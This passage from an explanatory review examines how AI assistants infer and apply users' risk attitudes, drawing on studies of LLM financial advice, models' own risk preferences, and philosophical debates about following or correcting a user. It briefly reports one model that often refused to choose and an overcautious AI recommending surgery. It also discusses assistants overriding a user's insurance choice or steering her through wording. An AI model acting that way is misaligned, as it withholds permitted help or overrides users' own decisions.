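The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have become more cautious. However, in a German and Swiss study that collected answers six months apart, with no crisis in between, the advice changed by similar amounts.

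Some change in the advice is reasonable, because the answer does contain information. Bakshi and colleagues calculated how much by treating each answer as the person's true attitude plus random error. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in answers. An adviser who already knows those facts should multiply any change in the answer by

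(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

If a client moves up one level, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should therefore move up only a third of a level. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this rule implies. This comparison assumes that each model responds fully to a client's attitude when told that the answer is very reliable, and that every change of answer is an error. If the true reliability were 0.8, six of the models would still react 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as they should, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be roughly right.

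The researchers also tried to make the advice steadier by telling the models that people's answers were unreliable. The models then moved everyone towards a middling portfolio, advising clients who had refused all financial risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's new answer was one level away from the old one. When asked, the client said in one version that the new answer was a mistake and in another that it was deliberate.

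| | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given immediately | 33.5 points | 100% |
| With a warning about unreliable answers | 17.8 points | 52% |
| After one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The researchers supplied both the question and a clear reply, but real clients won't always know why their answer has changed. Still, unlike the warning, a single question could show whether the answer had changed because of a mistake or a change of mind.

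### Advice over a lifetime

People seeking advice don't usually fill in a standard profile. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing. The researchers then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year of their adult lives, and compared the results with those of a life-cycle model, which calculates how someone facing uncertain income and returns should spend and save. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

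On the whole, the advice would move people closer to the theory. Nearly everyone would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. But GPT-5.2 favoured round numbers and simple rules. It also recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them, and advised retired people to spend too little of their wealth.

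Whether retired people should spend more depends partly on what money will be worth to them if they need care. For many of the Vanguard clients in the earlier survey, it would be worth a great deal. Choukhmane and colleagues left insurance decisions out of their study, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would ask users about this.

GPT-5.2 also recommended fewer shares to women than to men. About two-thirds of the gap in diversified funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third remained when the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests. The model may have used gender to estimate how much risk the person would accept.

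### Risk attitudes of the models themselves

When a model has to make a recommendation without information about the user's risk attitude, its own tendencies may determine the choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on choices based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, described the outcomes as gains or losses, and gave either the probabilities or a list of past results.

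The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a hypothetical agent that always takes the highest average payoff. For the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. The conversational models also chose differently when the researchers reordered or reworded the options, and very differently when shown past results instead of probabilities. A conversational assistant might therefore give a household different advice after reading the household's claims history than after reading the risk that history implies. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the groups.

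Neither group behaved much like people, but it is harder to say whether the models weight probabilities as people do. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices made with stated probabilities. Both versions have a parameter, γ, that equals 1 when there is no weighting. In one version, γ was 0.79 for people and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, which suggests that they weight probabilities almost identically. In the other, γ for people was 0.13, which implies extreme distortion and is very different from the models' values. Both versions fitted the data about equally well, so these estimates cannot settle the question.

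Other experiments have had different results. In a betting task with coloured boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek distorted probabilities more than people did. The models treated likely events as even more likely and unlikely events as even less likely, the reverse of the usual pattern in prospect theory. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) studied older models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that larger and more advanced models made fewer mistakes on questions about beliefs but gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, including some of Kahneman and Tversky's.

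More recent models behave differently again. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) comes from Rethink Priorities, the research group whose reports on risk alignment include the example of Nate and Kate. In one test, the researchers offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. On their scale, a model that chooses only by the average payoff should switch from the gamble to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.6, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The newer GPT models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models increasingly just calculate the average, which is the same however a question is worded.

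Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the options were presented, compared with less than 0.2 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

Even a consistent answer to one question is a poor guide to a model's other choices. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk in a gamble worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid one worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% at the low stakes and 24% at the high ones. Choices also depended on who would benefit when Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves, and then for a human user whose preferences the models had to estimate.

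| Switching point, in tokens | For itself | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

Five of the models were clearly more cautious for a human. These figures reflect what each model assumes about people in general, so a user who gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 the same decision might get opposite advice. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, so their results provide little evidence about how the models treat small probabilities. They also note that they did not separate attitudes to risk from the value of additional tokens or dollars.

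Some differences between models may carry over from one kind of task to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 on steering a drone, prioritising patients and investing money. Each model rated the danger before choosing what to do, so the researchers could compare how boldly the models acted at the same perceived level of danger. Five of the models kept nearly the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone but the most cautious in the other two tasks, so a developer who had tested it only with the drone would have misjudged how it would handle investments.

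### Steering a model towards a requested attitude

The simplest way to change a model's risk attitude is to prompt it to take more or less risk. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of risk tolerance from personal finance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 when told to be aggressive and 15.9 when told to be cautious. The other models moved in the same directions, though Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged only from 25.0 to 33.3. Such prompts can make a model bolder or more cautious, but they don't precisely control by how much. Bini and colleagues similarly found that telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational.

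Wang and colleagues got more stable results from further training. They chose a target utility function, used it to choose one lottery from each of thousands of pairs, and trained the model to make the same choices. In practice, the target would come from a survey of the person or company using the model. In its standard form, their formula multiplies each utility by the stated probability, so a model trained to match such a target could copy Bob's dread of missing the rent, but not Carol's habit of treating 10% as 20%.

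Another approach changes a model's internal activity while it runs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's risk preferences from many choices between gambles, then looks for a matching pattern in its internal activity. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed the model's choices more than two other steering methods did, and also affected its risk judgments and its writing about risk.

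Describing the user to a model is a less reliable way to set its risk attitude than specifying the attitude directly. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) asked two models to answer as people of different ages and genders, and fitted prospect theory to their choices. Age and gender made little difference to the models' fitted risk preferences or loss aversion, although studies of people have found that they matter. But gender labels did change GPT-5.2's investment advice. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will infer the right risk attitude from a description of someone, or that it will ignore the description.

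### What nobody has tested on users

None of these studies tests whether an AI system can learn an individual user's probability weighting, or learn that money is worth more to a user in one state than in another. The studies of advice give the model a stated risk tolerance or a written request, and the studies that fit prospect theory to language models measure the models' own choices. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It adds patients' statements about risk or quality of life to medical cases and compares the recommendations of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but the models don't have to infer the preferences because the patients state them.

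In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate what a decision-maker wants together with specific kinds of error, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last action. Researchers could adapt this method for users, but so far Abels and colleagues have applied it to language models playing games about sharing resources. To check their estimates, they instructed each model to hold certain priorities. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, and estimates from one game helped predict choices in another. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games.

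Researchers could run a similar check with simulated clients whose probabilities and utilities they know. Ann and Dana would be a useful pair, because their past purchases are identical but the 15% forecast should lead only Ann to drop her policy. The researchers could see whether the assistant asks what a dollar would be worth to each client after a loss, and whether it changes its advice when Dana explains that she would need the money more.

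## Should an AI adviser follow or correct a user's risk preferences?

Dana and Carol both pay more for insurance than they can expect to get back, but an assistant has much less reason to question Dana. She accepts the 15% forecast and still pays $200 to cover an average loss of $150, because a dollar is worth 2.25 times as much to her if the loss occurs. Her decision weights equal the probabilities, so she would get the same advice whether the assistant followed her preferences or corrected her probability weighting. Her need for money after a loss is part of her values, and an adviser who overrode it would be replacing them with someone else's.

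The difficulty with Dana is finding out what a dollar is worth to her in each state, and she could be wrong about it herself. Someone who has never needed long-term care may not know how much it costs. An adviser can tell the client the cost and still let the client decide what the money is worth.

Carol's $150 policy is a harder case because the assistant's advice depends on whether it follows or corrects the extra weight she gives to the loss. An assistant has to recommend something even though philosophers disagree about whether such weights can be rational, and experiments haven't settled how many people would defend theirs after thinking them over.

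### Whose attitude to risk?

Human advisers and carers face the same question. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient with two possible treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years, an average loss of 1.8 years. Even if every year is worth the same to the patient, either choice seems reasonable, so a relative or doctor can't choose between the treatments from the probabilities and values alone.

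Thoma distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk people should use when choosing for someone else. The permissive view allows any reasonable attitude, including their own, the required view demands a particular one, such as risk neutrality, and the deferential view demands that person's own attitude. Buchak finds deference intuitive, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks we may reasonably be more cautious for other people than they would be for themselves. Ordinary practice doesn't settle the matter either, since a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu found that people's choices for others have little to do with their predictions of what the others would choose.

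Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these views to AI agents, which they divide into proxies and off-the-shelf tools. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, while the developer sets or tightly limits a tool's attitude to risk. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is a proxy, and it misrepresents that person if it takes far bigger risks than they would. A menu of retirement funds is a tool, because experts design a few options and savers pick one.

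Which model is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a gamble that could lose everything, but that leaves the client slightly richer than safe investments would have. If the client values caution only as a way to get money, they have lost nothing, which supports the tool model. If they also care about not running such risks, the adviser has taken away something they valued, which supports the proxy model. But even people who value caution only as a means may want to choose their own means, so the tool model needs other support.

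Some of that support comes from developers' responsibility for what their assistants do. A developer who let an investment assistant put a user's savings into lottery tickets would share the blame, even if the user had asked for them. Tools are also easier to test. The developer of a travel assistant with fixed settings can report how often people missed flights and how long they waited at airports under each setting, but an assistant tuned to one person has no such record.

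A person's attitudes to risk can also conflict. A saver who most wants to avoid a poor retirement may reach it with much less money by picking the safer investment every year. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for hypothetical portfolios held from 1970 to 2014. An initial $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, whose worst loss along the way was 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, whose worst loss was 44%. These figures cover only one period, but they show how much a proxy could cost its user by copying their caution one year at a time.

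A developer can also combine the two models. An assistant might copy the user's risk attitude within fixed limits, or start from a standard setting and move partway towards the user's.

### Which measures of risk attitude are reliable?

A proxy needs to know the user's attitude to risk, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think the methods that look most precise are among the least reliable. In a well-known test by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people choose ten times between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery rises from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. Someone who cares only about the average payout takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. Between 56% and 81% of people stayed with it longer, depending on the version of the test.

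Hypothetical answers to this test predict real choices poorly. Participants were more cautious when they would actually receive the prizes, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only if the money was real. Holt and Laury's later review of such tests found that different methods rank the same people in different orders of caution. If an assistant fitted a precise curve to a few hypothetical choices, the curve would reflect a good deal of noise.

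Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that this question gave a fairly reliable measure of their general attitude to risk. Answers about areas such as driving, health and money had correlations of about 0.5, and a single common factor accounted for about 60% of the variation.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into five broad classes by their answer on a risk-tolerance scale from 0 to 10. For an international flight, the assistant would plan for users who answered 0 or 1 to arrive at the airport six hours early, those who answered 4 to 6 three hours early, and those who answered 9 or 10 one hour early. If a user kept choosing shorter waits, the assistant would adjust their travel bookings but not their investments.

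Broad classes avoid false precision, but the answers used to assign people to them can still change, as they did in the American survey that Bakshi and colleagues used. A single scale also can't describe Carol well if she has the 1992 weights, which make her cautious when a loss is unlikely and bold when it is likely. If Dana gave the same answer as Carol, the assistant would put them in the same class, although only Carol's weights are in dispute.

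### One rescue or a hundred

Developers decide how thousands of copies of a system will behave, a decision no single user faces. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma asks whether such a system should act for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, or for the designer or regulator who controls all the copies. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more people on average, but she thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue. Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices in advance, all in the same way, and the results are independent.

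| | One choice | 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue | 1 person saved | 100 people saved |
| Uncertain rescue | 1.5 saved on average, with a 50% chance of saving nobody | 150 saved on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100 |

Insisting on the certain rescue seems unreasonable for the designer, because it will almost certainly let more people die. A system acting for individual coordinators may therefore need to be cautious, while one acting for the designer should be risk-neutral in every case. Thoma points out that this differs from a coordination problem such as a traffic jam, where each driver can see the benefit of a common rule. One rescue doesn't affect the chances of another, so a cautious coordinator gains nothing in their own case from the designer's rule.

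Thoma thinks both answers have drawbacks. Reasonable people differ about risk, which is a reason for companies and governments not to impose one attitude on everyone, and the individual user often bears the consequences. But the designer's choice does determine thousands of outcomes. Artificial agents are usually built to maximise the expected value of a score, which already favours the designer's perspective, and Thoma notes that people in the field seldom acknowledge this.

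The argument is weaker for private insurance than for rescues. Suppose an assistant persuades a million people like Carol to refuse the $150 policy. They will almost certainly save about $50 million a year in total, but about 100,000 of them will each lose $1,000, and the others' savings won't compensate them. A rescue service exists to save as many people as it can, whereas Carol didn't ask the assistant to increase its users' total wealth. The total is also predictable only if the losses are independent. They wouldn't be if the assistant put everyone's savings into the same shares, because a crash would affect all of them at once.

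The designer's argument does apply to a single person who faces many small risks. Someone who turns down every extended warranty will probably save money over a lifetime. An assistant that handles all these decisions can treat them as one package, like the 100 bets that Rhoda would gladly accept together.

Expected utility theory doesn't settle whether Carol should change. People often refuse a single favourable gamble but would accept a long series of them, and the economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1963 that the theory cannot easily accommodate both choices. But many economists treat utility as whatever numbers represent a person's consistent preferences. As Thoma explains, the theory then requires only consistency, which people could achieve either by accepting the single gamble or by refusing the series. An adviser who wants to correct Carol needs some other reason to think that her caution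 is what should change.

### Caution as a default

An assistant often knows nothing about a user's attitude to risk. Buchak (2017) proposed using the person's own attitude if we know it, and otherwise assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to make them late by getting the belts repaired, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) linked the problem of taking risks for one person to that of sharing benefits and burdens among several.

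The carpool example is persuasive partly because arriving late does little harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule is based on the harm of exposing people to losses and leaves out the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose financial planner is too timid has a legitimate complaint. Treating a loss as worse than a missed gain of the same size is already a cautious attitude, so it can't justify caution. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, goes further, arguing that we may sometimes take a risk for another person even when it doesn't have the best average result. Such risks seem easiest to justify when all the options are bad.

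The default could also be expensive for users. With the risk function r(p) = p^2.6, which is close to the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable, a 10% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − 0.9^2.6, or about 0.24. An assistant that used this default and assumed linear utility would tell strangers to pay up to $240 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $1,000, when even Carol would pay only $200.

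Mogensen asks what could justify deferring to people's attitudes to risk when a choice affects more than one person. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have Rhoda's attitude to risk, and we have to choose one of two lotteries for them.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery E, Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Lottery E, Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
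| Lottery F, Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery F, Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Lottery E gives Afryea Allais's gamble A and Beom-seok gamble D, while lottery F gives them B and C, so both prefer F. Whichever ticket comes up, the two lotteries pay out the same two sums and differ only in who receives them, so someone who cares only about total welfare has no reason to prefer either. Mogensen concludes that deference must rest on respect for each person, not on good results alone. This is an objection to Pettigrew's proposal to merge people's risk attitudes into one, with extra weight for cautious people, and apply it to total welfare. A developer who did that with its users' attitudes could choose E even though both users prefer F.

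Buchak extends her default to decisions such as climate policy, which mainly affect future people. Mogensen replies that we can't calculate how good a gamble is for someone who will exist in only some of its outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. An assistant's users already exist, so this objection doesn't affect the default for them.

### Attitudes that users endorse

Deferring to people's attitudes to risk is less appealing when they dislike those attitudes. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) imagines one patient who always plays it safe but wishes they could take the risks that some benefits require, and another who habitually takes risks but would rather not. A doctor who acted on either attitude would make choices that are bad by the patient's own standards. Makins concludes that doctors should defer to the attitudes that patients endorse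 on reflection.

This also answers an objection based on Buchak's theory, which treats an attitude to risk as a way of pursuing one's aims rather than as one of those aims. According to the objection, a doctor has no more reason to copy a patient's caution than to agonise over a decision because the patient would have agonised over it. Makins replies that patients can still have wishes about how much risk to take, and the doctor can respect those.

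Users can't endorse an AI adviser's risk attitude if they don't know what it is. In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that there is no "right" risk attitude, and that people should be able to see an AI system's attitude and, where possible, adjust it. She describes a woman whose mammogram and needle biopsy were both essentially negative, though the images were slightly unclear. A cautious AI system recommended a surgical test. The woman declined after a second medical opinion, and 25 years later she was still free of cancer.

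Paté-Cornell says the decision turned out to be right, but a good outcome doesn't prove the decision was good. The woman also knew more than the system about her health and family history, so she may have disagreed with it about the probability of cancer as well as how much risk to accept. A useful disclosure would separately state the estimated chance of cancer and the chance at which the system starts to recommend surgery.

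Paté-Cornell measures risk aversion by −U″(x)/U′(x), which shows how sharply a person's utility for money curves at a given level of wealth. Carol would score zero because her utility is linear. Dana would also score zero within each state, although she needs money more after a loss. A system that disclosed only this number would leave out what is distinctive about both of them.

The user's preferences may also be the wrong starting point for an AI adviser. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. They also argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. On their view, an assistant should meet standards for its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them, instead of trying to satisfy whatever the user prefers.

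For Carol, this would mean asking what the policy is for. If she says she couldn't pay the rent after a loss, she has a need like Bob's that the assistant missed. If she says she thought the 10% chance applied to each month, she has misunderstood the risk. But she may understand everything and simply want the security. The people negotiating the standards for a good assistant would still have to decide what it should recommend in that case, and they would include insurers as well as customers.

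### Four policies

An assistant could respond to Carol's $150 policy in at least four ways.

| Policy | Response to Carol |
|---|---|
| Follow | Recommends buying, because the cover is worth $200 by her own weights |
| Correct | Recommends refusing, because the cover pays back $100 on average |
| Show both | Gives both recommendations and explains that they differ by how much weight they give the 10% chance |
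| Ask her to reflect | Asks why she wants the cover and whether she endorses that much caution, then uses her answer |

Correcting Carol's risk preferences is the most paternalistic of these options if she has understood the facts. Mogensen argues that substituting our own attitude to risk for another person's shares a central wrong of paternalism, and may be even harder to justify if we admit that theirs is equally reasonable. This objection is weaker when the assistant only gives advice, because Carol can still buy the policy after being told that she is overpaying. If the assistant manages her insurance and cancels the policy, she may find out only after a loss.

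People seem to care about this difference. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. In 40% of cases, people preferred to consult an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They chose it more often than either adviser that recommended the favoured decision. For new tasks, they rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. These were moral dilemmas and hypothetical tasks, so people may behave differently with insurance. But the results suggest that many users would accept disagreement from an adviser and still not want it to act for them.

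An assistant that follows Carol's risk preferences leaves her open to exploitation. An insurer that learned how much she would pay could charge her $199, and the assistant would approve, although she would pay $99 a year more than she got back on average. Comparing prices would limit the damage only if another insurer charged less. Correcting her preferences protects her from high premiums but gives more power to whoever sets the corrected weights, such as a company that wants her to put the money in its investment funds. The correction can also be wrong, as it would be for the surgery patient if the doctor used average weights that didn't fit that patient. Showing both recommendations at least lets Carol see how much extra she is paying for security.

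None of the four policies is enough to protect other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that goes 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because its passenger is very anxious not to be late. The passenger's caution about being late makes the car drive recklessly. Correcting the passenger's decision weights might not slow the car down, because danger to others counts in the calculation only as much as the passenger cares about it. Limits on what the car may do therefore have to come from outside the passenger's preferences. Paté-Cornell suggests that passengers might one day set a car's risk aversion with a knob, but notes that there could be liability problems if the car crashed on a high-risk setting.

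An assistant that shows Carol both recommendations can still influence her through its choice of words. It could tell her that she would be wasting $50 a year, or that $50 a year buys peace of mind. It has even more influence if it asks her to reflect, because it can steer her towards an answer with its questions. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people changed their choices to fit a rule of rational choice no more often than they did to fit its opposite. If Carol changes her mind after a conversation with an assistant, that alone doesn't show she has thought the matter through. Developers could test for undue influence by randomly varying which recommendation comes first. If the order determined what similar users bought, the assistant would in effect be choosing for them.

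Reflection also takes time. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian after alerting its human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this that approval sought at the last second isn't real endorsement. They also suggest that after a bad result, an assistant could tell the user how likely it had been and ask whether to keep making such decisions. The answer would be informative, but someone who has just lost money may be unusually cautious, so the assistant should ask again later.

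Carol's policy costs little, the decision isn't urgent, and she would bear most of the consequences herself. The assistant should show her both recommendations and ask why she wants the cover, since this could reveal a mistaken belief or hidden need that it would miss by simply following or correcting her weights. If she still wants to pay $150, the assistant should buy the policy. Correction is easier to defend for small, repeated risks, if the user has agreed in advance, and for public services such as the rescue centre, whose purpose is to achieve the best total outcome.
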